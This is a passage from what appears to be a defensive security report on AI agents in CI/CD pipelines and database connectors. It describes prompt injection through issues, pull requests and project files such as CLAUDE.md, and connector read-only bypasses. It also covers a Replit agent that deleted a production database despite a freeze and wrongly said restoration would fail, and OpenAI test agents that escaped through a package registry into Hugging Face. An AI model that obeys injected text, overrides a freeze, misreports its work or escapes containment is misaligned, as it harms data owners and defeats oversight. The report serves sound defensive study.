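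More than 23,000 repositories used the component. According to a social-media post reproduced by the security company Intruder, 218 of them exposed secrets, and the attack was first aimed at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. The post is weak evidence for that figure, which would mean that fewer than 1% of the repositories leaked anything. Such a low share is plausible, though, because a repository could leak secrets only if its workflow ran with a compromised version during the attack. Any count based on public logs would also miss private repositories. According to the advisory on Ecosyste.ms, a site that collects data about software packages, public repositories were at the highest risk because strangers could read their logs.

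The number was low partly because of luck. If nobody had noticed for a month, far more of the 23,000 would probably have run the malicious code. The incident is also a clear case of common-cause failure, since unrelated teams had the same breach on the same afternoon because their pipelines loaded the same component. A company that runs two separate pipelines as a precaution gains little if both load that component.

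### When the submitter is an agent with an account

Much of this protection depends on distinguishing outsiders from members, and a company's coding agent normally counts as a member. It pushes branches directly to the repository, so GitHub's limits on forks don't apply to it, and a workflow on its branch can use the repository's secrets unless the operator has restricted this. The operator can restore some of the protection by making the agent contribute from a fork, as an outsider would.

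Indirect poisoned pipeline execution looks like an agent's ordinary work, which includes editing tests and build scripts that the pipeline then runs. The server's records may look almost the same whether a test uses a database password to check a query or copies the password for another purpose.

Exploiting a flaw can be easier to detect than misusing a pipeline that an agent is allowed to run. CVE-2026-3854 was a flaw in how GitHub's servers handled push options. Exploiting it always made the server run code that normal operations never used. GitHub searched its records for that code and traced every use to Wiz's tests, so it could say with confidence that nobody else had exploited the flaw. A similar search would not find an agent that misused a pipeline it was allowed to run.

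Having an account also changes which of the published flaws matter most:

| Flaw | What an outsider needs | Position of a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| TeamCity, CVE-2026-63077 | A network route to the server | Its code often has one, from a runner |
| Jenkins, CVE-2024-23897 | Permission to view the server, to read whole files | Usually has permission, so that it can see build results |
| GitHub Enterprise Server, CVE-2026-3854 | An account that can push to some repository | Has one |
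| GitLab, CVE-2023-7028 | A mailbox to receive the reset message | Often has none |
| GitLab, CVE-2023-4812 | An account and an approved merge request | Gets both in the course of its work |
| tj-actions, CVE-2025-30066 | Logs that the public can read | Often reads private logs to see why a test failed |

A second mistake made the damage from CVE-2026-3854 worse. Part of the attack depended on code that belonged to a different GitHub product and should not have been on those servers. An older installation method had left the code out, but GitHub did not carry the exclusion over when it changed the method. GitHub has since removed the code, which would limit a similar attack. Companies that run their own GitHub servers had to install the fix themselves, and 88% of those servers were still vulnerable when Wiz published its findings, according to Help Net Security's *88% of self-hosted GitHub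 servers exposed to RCE, researchers warn (CVE-2026-3854)*.

In *High-Severity Security Issue Affecting TeamCity On-Premises (CVE-2026-44413)*, Gallo described a flaw that let a logged-in user expose parts of a TeamCity server's API to unauthorized users. All self-hosted versions up to 2025.11.4 had the flaw, and version 2026.1 fixed it. If the account belongs to an agent, an outsider might be able to use it through prompt injection.

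CVE-2023-4812 affected human approval, the control that operators of agents rely on most. GitLab can require the people responsible for certain files to approve changes to those files before they are merged. Until January 2024, a user could add changes to a merge request after it was approved, and the earlier approval still satisfied the rule, so the merged code could include changes the reviewer had never seen. Hossen found the same kind of gap in approvals of single files, where it did not require a flaw in the server.

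GitLab scored this flaw 7.6 and fixed it in the same release as the password-reset flaw, which scored 10.0. That ranking was right for most companies, but an agent with no mailbox and an account that can open merge requests could have exploited only the lower-scored flaw.

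## AI agents as steps in a CI/CD pipeline

Many projects now run an AI agent inside the pipeline. When someone opens an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request, a workflow passes the text to a model, which may sort the issue, review the change or repair a failed build. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 search of GitHub for workflow files that refer to the main vendors' agents. The search found about 30,300 files for Anthropic's Claude Code, 2,200 for OpenAI's Codex and 1,600 for Google's Gemini CLI.

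An agent that runs as a pipeline step is part of the intermediary. Suppose a company's coding agent pushes a branch, and a second agent reviews it in the pipeline. The reviewing agent may have credentials that the coding agent lacks. Whether the coding agent is contained then depends partly on how the reviewing agent responds to text the coding agent wrote.

### How the pipeline becomes a confused deputy

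The agent works on a runner that holds a token for the repository, a key for the model provider and sometimes other secrets. On a public repository, anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, and an agent that sorts issues has to read it. If the model follows an instruction planted in the issue, the pipeline uses its credentials on behalf of the person who planted it, which is known as a confused deputy problem. GitHub can check whether the token permits an action, but it can't check whose instruction the agent is following.

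*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can cause harm. An agent with tools can misuse them directly, and a model without tools can give an answer that a later step of the workflow acts on. The paper's example is a simplified version of a workflow in OpenAI's Codex repository. The workflow put the title and text of each new issue into a prompt, asked Codex to choose labels and passed the answer to a second job, which applied them. Its settings let any GitHub user start the agent. A wrong label does little harm, but the same arrangement would be dangerous if the second job merged code.

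The usual remedy for script injection is to pass a stranger's text to the shell in a variable, which the shell can keep apart from commands. This doesn't work for an AI agent because the model receives data and commands as one stream of text. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues don't count a prompt that tells the model to ignore injected instructions as protection. They treat a workflow as protected only if something outside the model, such as a list of permitted users, keeps strangers from reaching the agent.

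### GitInject

Most earlier tests of prompt injection simulated the agent's tools. But whether an attack works in a pipeline may depend on details that a simulation leaves out, such as which credentials an earlier step left on the runner. Isbarov and colleagues therefore built GitInject to run real workflows. It creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a workflow, plants an attack in a pull request or issue, and lets GitHub run the workflow. It then inspects the result and deletes the repository.

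If a successful attack would leave a trace, such as a token in a comment, a program looked for it through GitHub's API, so an injected instruction couldn't influence the verdict. A missed flaw in a code review leaves no such trace, so a model judged those cases and the researchers checked every verdict.

They tested eleven attacks on workflows that used Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline, another coding agent. The attacker was always an outsider, and no maintainer had to approve the run. Since not every attack applied to every workflow, there were 23 combinations:

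| Aim of the attack | Combinations tested | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a credential | 10 | 5 |
| Make a reviewing agent miss a planted flaw | 6 | 5 |
| Reveal private information, such as a list of private repositories | 3 | 1 |
| Run up the owner's bill for the model | 4 | 4 |

A combination counts as successful if the attack worked against at least one tested model, so the total of 15 out of 23 overstates the risk for someone who uses only the most resistant model. The researchers ran each attack five times per model, and on GitHub it worked either all five times or never. Five failures are still weak evidence of safety, because they are consistent with a true success rate as high as 43%. The billing attack cost the owner about $1.11 per pull request with Claude Opus 4.7, so only a long campaign would do much damage.

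The most serious weakness involved files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, in which a project's owners leave standing instructions for coding agents. The workflow copies the contributor's version of the project onto the runner before the agent starts. If the contributor has added or changed one of these files, the agent loads it as guidance from the owners, although nobody has accepted the contribution. This table shows how many attacks succeeded against each model, leaving out the billing attack:

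| Model | Instruction in a pull request or issue | Instruction in a project file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

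Six of the nine models resisted every attack in the text of a pull request or issue, but seven followed both attacks in project files. One of these files made Claude overlook a security flaw that it had reported when the file was absent. In a test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, all the reworded versions of the instructions worked when placed in a project file, and none worked in a pull request.

The newest Claude and GPT models in the test resisted both kinds of attack, which suggests that training can help. But the newest Gemini model did not resist the project files, and two attacks per model are too few to predict how the next release will behave. The harness also makes the model's task unnecessarily hard by presenting a stranger's file as the owner's instructions, which leaves the model little basis for telling the difference.

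The weakness also exists outside GitHub. Isbarov and colleagues tried two of the attacks on Claude Code on GitLab and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the versions that used project files succeeded in all five runs on both platforms. Instructions in the pull request failed on GitLab, as they had on GitHub, but the attempt to steal a token this way succeeded in all five runs on Hugging Face. The researchers suspect that their Hugging Face setup did not separate the contributor's text from the owner's instructions, but they did not test this.

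### What appeared only in real execution

GitHub's standard checkout step saves the job's token in the git configuration of the working folder so that later steps can use it. An agent that can read the folder can read the token. A simulated folder has no token, so a simulator records the attack as a failure even when the model does what the attacker wants. Simulators also predicted success for attacks that a real sandbox blocked by removing a secret from the environment or refusing a network connection.

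Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators with real runs of 69 attack variants, 14 of which succeeded in the real runs. AgentDojo detected four of the 14 and raised eight false alarms. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted that every attack would fail, so they detected none of the 14. They still agreed with the real result more often than AgentDojo (79.7% against 73.9%), because 55 of the 69 variants did fail. The researchers note that the simulators were not designed for pipelines. An operator who uses a simulated score as evidence in a safety case should check whether the simulation includes the runner.

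Real execution also ruled out an attack by outsiders that had looked serious. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had suggested a way to abuse a workflow that repairs failed builds, and the attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. But the workflow never started from an outsider's fork, because GitHub leaves out a piece of information that the workflow checks for. The attack remains possible for anyone who can push a branch directly, including many companies' coding agents.

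The researchers then tried several defences against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests, and checked whether the agent could still complete five ordinary review tasks:

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Don't save the token during checkout | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
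| Remove Markdown files, including the instruction files | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All three of these | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

Not saving the token had no downside in these tests, so most projects should probably start there. The author filter stopped all nine attacks, but only because they all came from outsiders. It would admit a company's own coding agent. Preventing the reviewing agent from merging doesn't fix a bad review, and a person who relies on that review may still approve the flaw.

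One result doesn't apply to the default setup, because the researchers changed the Gemini workflow's trigger to the one that makes secrets available to pull requests from forks. Google documents this option with a security warning. Without the change, an outsider's pull request could not have exposed the Gemini API key.

### Public findings from December 2025 to August 2026

Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, published by the security company Aikido on 4 December 2025, reported prompt injection flaws in pipelines that used Gemini CLI, Claude Code, Codex or GitHub's AI Inference. The workflows combined the maintainers' instructions and strangers' text in a single prompt, and the boundary between the two failed. Aikido found at least five Fortune 500 companies affected. Google's Gemini CLI repository also had the flaw, which Google fixed within four days. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, Daelman called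 it "one of the first verified instances" of prompt injection directly compromising GitHub Actions workflows.

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack called Comment and Control, developed with help from researchers at Johns Hopkins University. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, it worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. The same boundary failed again, this time because of prompts injected through pull request titles, issue text and comments.

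The VibecodedThis blog post *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments* reports that all three vendors paid bounties but assigned no CVE numbers and published no advisories. If the post is right, an operator who relied on the CVE catalogue would have missed the finding. The academic paper *Comment and Control* (2026) lists the channels by which event data reaches the programs in a workflow. These include a file on the runner and requests to GitHub, so an agent can still get a stranger's text that was kept out of its prompt.

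Two reports about Anthropic's GitHub action followed in June. Microsoft (2026) reported on 5 June that the action could expose a workflow's secrets when it processed untrusted text. The action could remove credentials from the environment of shell commands, but this protection did not cover every tool.

The other report concerned the check on who may start the agent. The action can change a repository's code and workflow files by default, so it was supposed to run only for users with write access. The Hacker News (2026) explains that it also accepted automated accounts, on the assumption that administrators had installed them, although anyone can register one. According to GMO Flatt Security, only one of the action's two modes also checked that the user was human at the time. Anthropic gave the issues a severity score of 7.8 and paid a bounty.

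In August, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented flaws in all three vendors' agents at the Black Hat security conference. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged stole secrets from the vendors' own repositories, using the agents' default configurations. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) adds that a single untrusted GitHub issue could compromise a workflow.

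The boundary that failed in Google's Gemini CLI was the decision to trust a folder, which the tool normally asks a person to make. In a pipeline, where nobody was present to answer, it trusted the folder automatically and loaded its settings. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), the entry for CVE-2026-12537, reports that a malicious settings file could run code on the runner before the sandbox started. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0.

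OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) describes a related error, in which Gemini CLI ignored its detailed list of permitted commands when running in a mode that approves everything automatically. Google fixed both problems in Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and version 0.1.22 of its GitHub action. The fix can break workflows because their owners now have to declare a folder trusted. An owner who does this just to get a workflow running again, without hardening it against outsiders' files, would bring back much of the risk.

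Google published its advisory on 24 April, but the CVE entry did not appear until 24 June. Workflows that always used the latest Gemini CLI received the fix automatically, while those pinned to a particular version did not. Pinning had protected projects from the malicious update in the tj-actions compromise, but it can also delay a necessary one.

Anthropic's Claude Code failed to limit where data could go. Its tool for fetching web pages could visit a list of sites without asking permission, and the list covered all of Hugging Face, where anyone can publish. An injected instruction could leak data through visits to an attacker's pages there (CVE-2026-54316). MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026) scores the flaw 6.0 and says that version 2.1.163 fixed it. The score is moderate partly because it counts only the loss of confidentiality, but the confidential data on a runner may include the key for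 publishing a company's software.

In an OpenAI workflow, an agent that read strangers' text worked in the same folder as one that held a token. The two were less separate than they appeared, because the first could influence the instructions that the second would load. OpenAI moved them into separate jobs with separate copies of the project and made the sandbox read-only.

CISA's assessments in the CVE entries for the Google and Anthropic flaws both list exploitation as "none". CISA recorded each assessment within about half an hour of the entry's publication, so they are weak evidence of whether anyone exploited the flaws later.

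### A flaw introduced by an AI-suggested fix

Agents also write the workflow files. On 18 June 2026, Snowflake, a data storage and analysis company, changed a workflow in one of its public repositories. The change listed GitHub's Copilot Autofix as a co-author. The workflow copied new GitHub issues into Jira, the company's internal system for tracking work. According to *Wiz Red Agent Finds Its Way Into Snowflake's Internal Jira* (Nagli, 2026), the old version safely passed the issue's title in a variable, but the new one inserted it directly into a shell script.

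Anyone who opened an issue could now run commands on the runner. The workflow also had a condition that appeared to restrict who could start it, but the condition checked information that a new issue never contains, so it let everyone through.

Wiz's Red Agent, an AI tool that searches for vulnerabilities, found the flaw while scanning Snowflake's repositories under the company's disclosure programme. When its first attempt to exploit the flaw produced an error, it corrected the attempt, tried again and obtained a credential that could read Snowflake's internal engineering, compliance and bug bounty projects. Wiz reported the flaw on 23 June, and Snowflake repaired the workflow the same day and replaced the credential. Snowflake's logs showed that only Wiz had used the access.

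The workflow contained no AI agent, so this was ordinary script injection. Wiz sells security software and has an interest in a story about an AI tool catching an AI's mistake, but the change is on public record. The case shows that a change presented as a fix can make a safe workflow unsafe, and that an automated search can find the flaw within five days. One case can't show whether AI tools make this error more often than people do.

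### How common vulnerable workflows are

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues published the largest measurement so far of the conditions for such attacks. They began with 1,033 reusable GitHub actions that were listed in the AI category or found by keyword search. Only 21 offered any control over who could start them. Of the ten most used by other projects, only Anthropic's and OpenAI's main actions had such a control, and a project could set it to let anyone start the action.

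The researchers then built a program that follows text from an issue, comment or pull request through a workflow to see whether it can reach an agent or a sensitive command. They ran it on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. The program flagged 519 vulnerabilities, and the researchers confirmed that 496 were exploitable, including 343 that nobody had reported before. They prioritized 187 of the new ones for reporting. By the time the paper appeared, maintainers had responded to 26 of these and had accepted or fixed 24.

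If each vulnerability were in a different workflow, about 3.7% of the workflows would be affected. A vulnerability counts as exploitable if a stranger's text can reach the agent or a later command without an effective check, whether or not a particular model would obey it. GitInject's results suggest that many newer models would refuse a direct request in an issue. But the 3.7% excludes private repositories and vulnerabilities that the program missed. It also doesn't cover a company's own agent, because Wang and colleagues considered only outsiders and contributors with few privileges.

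### Attacks seen in use

The findings from PromptPwnd to Black Hat were all demonstrations by researchers, but at least one real attack of this type has caused damage. In February 2026, someone hid an instruction in the title of an issue on Cline's repository, where a Claude-based agent sorted new issues. According to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action*, the attackers stole an npm publishing token and released an unauthorised version of Cline. Over eight hours, that version installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on about 4,000 developers' machines.

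The agent sorted issues, while a separate workflow published releases. Wang and colleagues explain that the attackers then compromised the release workflow through GitHub's build cache, which stores files for reuse between runs. Giving an agent a minor task therefore protects a project only if the agent's workflow shares nothing important with the others.

Later that month, an autonomous bot called HackerBot-Claw searched for badly configured workflows in projects belonging to Microsoft, Datadog and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. It tried to manipulate a Claude-based reviewer through a project file, and The Next Web reports that Claude detected the attempt and refused. The refusal is encouraging because the same method worked against most of the models in GitInject, but it is only one case.

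Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, measured how often people try such attacks. They searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but that an agent receives. After reviewing thousands of candidates by hand, they found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. Thirty-nine of the attacks were in issues.

The attacks were rare, but many were carefully aimed. Twenty-four addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and 19 targeted repositories of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had probably read the workflow first. Nineteen tried to steal secrets. Another 16 tried to make the agent do the attacker a favour, and 11 of those were attempts from one account to get agents to promote its repositories. The owner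 of a small online game let an agent implement players' requests, and one player asked for a new command that would secretly award that player a million points.

The count could overstate or understate criminal activity. It may include some researchers seeking bounties, because Nakibly and Babo excluded only tests that were clearly harmless. It omits attacks in visible text, and it doesn't show how many attacks worked. To estimate that, Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 attacks offline against five models acting as the targeted agents. One small, fast model carried out 19% of the attacks, and none succeeded once the two researchers had removed the hidden comments. Projects often choose small models for sorting issues because the work is simple and frequent, so this model's result, the weakest of the five, may be the most relevant.

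Attacks made up only 2% of the hidden text directed at AI. Two thirds were messages that projects' own agents and tools used to coordinate work, such as a note that one agent had claimed an issue. This use grew fivefold in four months. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 messages that recorded an approval or a bypassed check. Anyone who can comment can write a message that looks the same, so a forged approval may pass for a real one unless the reader verifies who wrote it.

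## Databases and the connectors that give agents access to them

An agent repairing a program often needs to see the data that made the program fail, so operators give it access to a database, usually through a connector. Many operators want this access to be read-only, so that the agent can read records but not change or delete them. Databases have detailed permissions that can enforce this limit, but many connectors try to enforce it themselves, and several failed to do so in 2025 and 2026.

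### Two places to enforce a limit

Connectors usually send their queries in SQL, the standard language for reading and changing databases. A connector can inspect each query and reject any that would change data. Alternatively, the operator can have the connector log in with a role that lacks write permission, so that the database rejects those queries.

The connector's check is weaker because it has to predict from the text of a query what the database will do. SQL has many ways to change data, and each database adds its own. If the connector interprets a query differently from the database, a forbidden operation can get through, much as forbidden paths got past git's checks. The database doesn't have to predict, because it applies its permissions while it runs the query. Its check also covers every program that uses the role, including forgotten connectors.

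A mistake in the connector also does more damage if the connector's database role has broad privileges, because the agent can then do anything the connector's login allows. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), an advisory about Amazon's PostgreSQL connector, calls a role with minimal privileges the strongest control and treats the connector's list of forbidden inputs as an additional layer.

Permissions don't limit a superuser, PostgreSQL's most powerful kind of role. PostgreSQL's security team doesn't consider anything a superuser does to be a vulnerability. If a connector logs in as a superuser, only the connector's own check limits what the agent can do.

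### Read-only connectors that allowed writing

Anthropic's reference connector for PostgreSQL ran each query inside a read-only transaction, a group of statements during which PostgreSQL refuses to write. PostgreSQL enforced this correctly, but Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains that the connector's underlying library accepted several statements in one request. An agent could therefore end the transaction early in a request, and PostgreSQL would run the remaining statements with the login's full rights.

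The fix was to send each query in a form that can contain only one statement, and to close the connection after every call. The connector had been reusing connections, so one caller could change a setting that then disrupted other callers' queries. A restricted role alone would not have prevented this.

Anthropic released the connector on 19 November 2024, and a researcher reported the flaw eight days later. Datadog found it independently and reported it, with a fix, in April 2025. Anthropic repaired the source code and archived the project on 29 May, but had not published a repaired package when Datadog's study appeared in August. People were still downloading the flawed package about 21,000 times a week. Zed Industries had released a repaired copy in April, but users had to know about it and switch.

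Trend Micro found a flaw in Anthropic's reference connector for the SQLite database that let user-supplied text become part of an SQL command. Anthropic had archived that connector too and planned no fix, although other developers had already copied its code.

Amazon's connector, like the guard in simple-git, failed because its list of forbidden inputs was incomplete. An attacker could change data despite the read-only limit by putting SQL into content that a logged-in user then submitted. AWS fixed the flaw in version 1.1.7 and announced it in September 2026.

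In July 2026 the penetration tester Maximilian Hildebrand reported ways around the read-only limits of 14 SQL connectors, according to Draxlr's *MCP Servers for SQL*. The failures fell into three patterns, so they were probably related. Draxlr's account is second-hand and gives the wrong date for Datadog's study, so the figure of 14 is less reliable than the individual advisories.

Akamai, an internet infrastructure and security company, used an AI-supported tool to examine about 300 official connectors and described flaws in three:

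| Connector | Error | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|
| Apache Doris | It did not check the database name that came with a query, and checked only the first part of the query itself | Fixed in December 2025 |
| Apache Pinot | It could accept queries over the network without a login, and checked only how each query began | Added an optional login, but left the weak query check |
| Alibaba RDS | It gave out stored descriptions of database tables without a login | Declined to fix it |

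Akamai calls the three representative of a broader problem, but doesn't report how many of the others it found sound. The missing logins are a different failure from a weak read-only check. A connector without a login lets anyone who can reach its network address use its database credentials. That could include a sandboxed agent that nobody meant to give database access.

### The Supabase demonstration

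A connector can also leak data when the database permits every query it sends. In mid-2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated this with the connector for Supabase, a service that hosts PostgreSQL databases. In the demonstration, a company stored its customers' support tickets in the same database as its secrets. A customer submitted a ticket containing instructions for an AI agent. When a developer asked the coding agent Cursor to list the latest tickets, the agent followed those instructions and copied private data into the ticket, where the customer could see it.

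The database used row-level security, a set of rules about which rows each role may see. According to Pomerium, a company that sells access-control software, the customer could create only their own tickets and messages, and human support staff had no access to the sensitive tables. But the agent used a service role, which bypasses all row-level security, according to General Analysis as quoted in Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

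Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) objects that the connector does not bypass these rules and that the database still enforces them. Both descriptions are accurate in a sense, because the rules exempt the service role. The connector did have higher privileges in this case, as Supabase acknowledges, and the agent became a confused deputy by using them on the customer's behalf.

Willison calls the underlying combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out. The support tickets provided the last two, because the attacker could write to them and read them.

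By September 2025 Supabase had added a read-only mode and settings to limit the connector to one project and turn off groups of tools. Read-only mode would have stopped the agent from writing the secrets into the ticket. An agent with another way to send data, such as email, could still leak them, and Supabase still considered prompt injection the main concern in that mode.

Supabase also wrapped query results in warnings that told the model not to follow commands inside them, and experimented with a classifier to detect dangerous text. It tested the warnings on less capable models, which are easier to mislead. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, and the company concluded that its users should never connect agents to production data, the live data of a working service. It planned to add access tokens limited to particular tools and data, and a connector that would follow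 customers' existing permissions.

Supabase knew of no customer who had lost data this way. But many of its customers build applications alone, without a security team, and work directly on their production databases. They might not notice a leak that used only permitted queries.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a company that offers online programming tools, deleted a production database without any attacker being involved. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an application with the agent. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

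Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, but nothing in Replit's system enforced the freeze. Lemkin had assumed that development and live data were separate, but Replit kept both in a single database, and the agent had full access to it. The agent's login allowed every command it ran, so there was no software flaw to fix or to enter in the CVE catalogue.

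Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it attributed the deletion to panic after some queries returned no data. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, since the agent also told Lemkin that restoring the database would not work, and he then restored it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better tools for restoring data, and a planning-only mode for the agent. That mode would have let Lemkin keep discussing the project during the freeze, but SaaStr doubted that it would enforce a freeze. Separating the databases matters more because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

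According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database. For most applications, it can read production data through a replica, a read-only copy. These restrictions prevent the agent from deleting production data the same way again, but an agent that can read customers' records could still leak them.

Changes can still reach production indirectly. If the agent removes a column from the development database, Replit applies the same change to the production database when the user publishes the application. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and waits for approval, so preventing this kind of loss depends on the user reading the warning.

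### Flaws in database software

Permissions in the database are stronger than checks in a connector, but they still depend on the database's own code. A program that puts untrusted text in an SQL command has to quote it so that the database treats it as data. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-1094* (2025) describes four quoting functions that did not properly neutralise quotation characters in text with invalid encoding. If an application used the result to build input for psql, PostgreSQL's command-line program, whoever supplied the text could add SQL commands. The flaw was rated 8.1 out of 10 for severity, and PostgreSQL fixed it in February 2025. It affected only some patterns of use, which could include a script that passes an agent's text to psql.

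Redis, a database often used for temporary data, had a more serious flaw. Redis lets users run small scripts inside the server, and a malicious script could make the server use memory it had already released. This could let the script's author run code on the machine. InfoQ's *Redis Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability Discovered after 13 Years* (2025) reports that the flaw, CVE-2025-49844, also affected Valkey, a related database. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0.

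Redis's *Security Advisory* (Lakhani, 2025) says that an attacker must log in to exploit the Lua use-after-free flaw in Redis, while Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Redis Lua Use-After-Free Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) says that no login is necessary. They may differ because Redis can be configured to accept users without a login. For an agent that already has a login, the flaw is equally serious either way.

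Redis fixed the flaw in version 8.2.2 and the corresponding older releases in October 2025. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-49844*, operators who could not update could instead deny users permission to run scripts. An operator who had already done so, perhaps because the agent did not need scripts, would have been protected before anyone knew of the flaw. Lakhani reported no evidence of exploitation. The advisory twice misstated which version of Redis's commercial edition contained the fix, so some customers who had updated promptly had to update again.

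PostgreSQL's published vulnerabilities increased rapidly over the following year. Its November 2025 release fixed 2, and the releases of February, May and August 2026 fixed 5, 11 and 28. The next release, version 18.7, fixed 50. Twenty-eight of those 50 had a severity score of 8.8, and an attacker with an ordinary login could exploit them without any action by another user.

The increase probably reflects more people looking for flaws, often with AI, rather than worse code. PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* (2026) credit a researcher working with Anthropic's Claude with finding or helping to find three of the August flaws, and a member of OpenAI's Codex Security with three others. One of those, CVE-2026-14669, was a memory error in a function that formats dates and numbers as text. It could easily crash the server, and PostgreSQL had received reports of exploits that used it to run code. Eleven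 people were credited with reporting it.

A read-only role normally can't prevent an attack on this function, because formatting a date doesn't change any data. PostgreSQL's permission checks are part of the same program as the faulty function, so an attacker who takes control of that program can ignore them. Narrow roles still keep an agent away from some faulty code. Six of the 28 flaws rated 8.8 in version 18.7 were in PostgreSQL's support for functions written in Perl or Tcl, which an operator can leave uninstalled.

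Other flaws were in the permission checks themselves. In CVE-2026-14666, PostgreSQL could reuse a saved query plan after a role's memberships had changed, and so apply outdated row-level security rules. In CVE-2026-120154, one type of insert command could read rows that those rules should have hidden. These flaws scored only 4.2 and 4.3, but an operator who relies on row-level security to keep an agent away from customers' data should give them more weight than the scores suggest.

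An agent with its own development database can still put other machines at risk. PostgreSQL can export a database as a script that can be restored elsewhere. The August release fixed CVE-2026-18408, which let a superuser of the original server run commands on the machine that restored the script. An earlier fix for the same problem had been incomplete. An agent may well be a superuser of its development database, so operators need to treat an export from that database as cautiously as a git folder the agent has worked in.

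### Code, connectors and granted rights

Updates and narrow permissions protect against different failures:

| Case | What failed | Would an update have helped? | Would a narrower role have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's PostgreSQL connector | Connector | Yes, but only by switching to another maker's copy | Yes, except against disruption of other callers |
| Amazon's PostgreSQL connector | Connector | Yes | Yes |
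| Supabase demonstration | Granted rights | No | Yes, if it excluded the secrets |
| Replit deletion | Granted rights | No | Yes |
| Redis, CVE-2025-49844 | Database code | Yes | Yes, if it could not run scripts |
| PostgreSQL, CVE-2026-14669 | Database code | Yes | Probably not |

These six cases were selected, so they can't show how often each fix would help in general, but a database role with narrower permissions would have helped in more of them than a software update. The Replit deletion is the only one of the six known to have damaged a real company's data.

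The order of importance may differ for an agent that is good at finding software flaws and is trying to get out. Such an agent might not need generous permissions if it can send any SQL to a program that had 50 vulnerabilities fixed in one release. Connectors are poor at judging free-form queries, but one that offers only fixed operations can help because it reduces how much of the database's code the agent can reach. Microsoft (2026) describes such a connector, which exposes only the tables, views and stored procedures listed in its configuration, and only the operations that the current role may use.

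A connector that only runs predefined queries is also less useful. Datadog points out that ordinary applications don't let users run arbitrary SQL, but that agents often need more open-ended tools. An agent investigating an unexpected customer record, for example, may need a query that nobody thought to include.

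## The failure of a package registry at OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they reached the internet through the package registry OpenAI had given them for installing software. The incident is the clearest public test so far of whether an intermediary can contain capable agents.

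Most of the detail comes from OpenAI's own technical report, published on 26 August. Others have confirmed parts of OpenAI's account. Hugging Face described the break-in from its side, and JFrog, which makes the registry software, has released fixes for flaws that OpenAI reported.

### Why OpenAI used a registry

The agents' code ran in containers with ordinary tools such as a shell and Python. Many tasks needed libraries that weren't in the container. OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package registry, to fetch these libraries so that the containers would not need internet access. Some workloads could also read web pages through a separate, centrally controlled cache.

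OpenAI wanted to prevent uncontrolled traffic, visits to forbidden sites and network activity that it couldn't trace to a particular model. Putting one internal server between the containers and the internet is a sensible way to do this. But the design depended on the registry enforcing its list of permitted operations, which is hard to check for a program as large as Artifactory. JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases* shows that Artifactory handles more than a dozen package formats.

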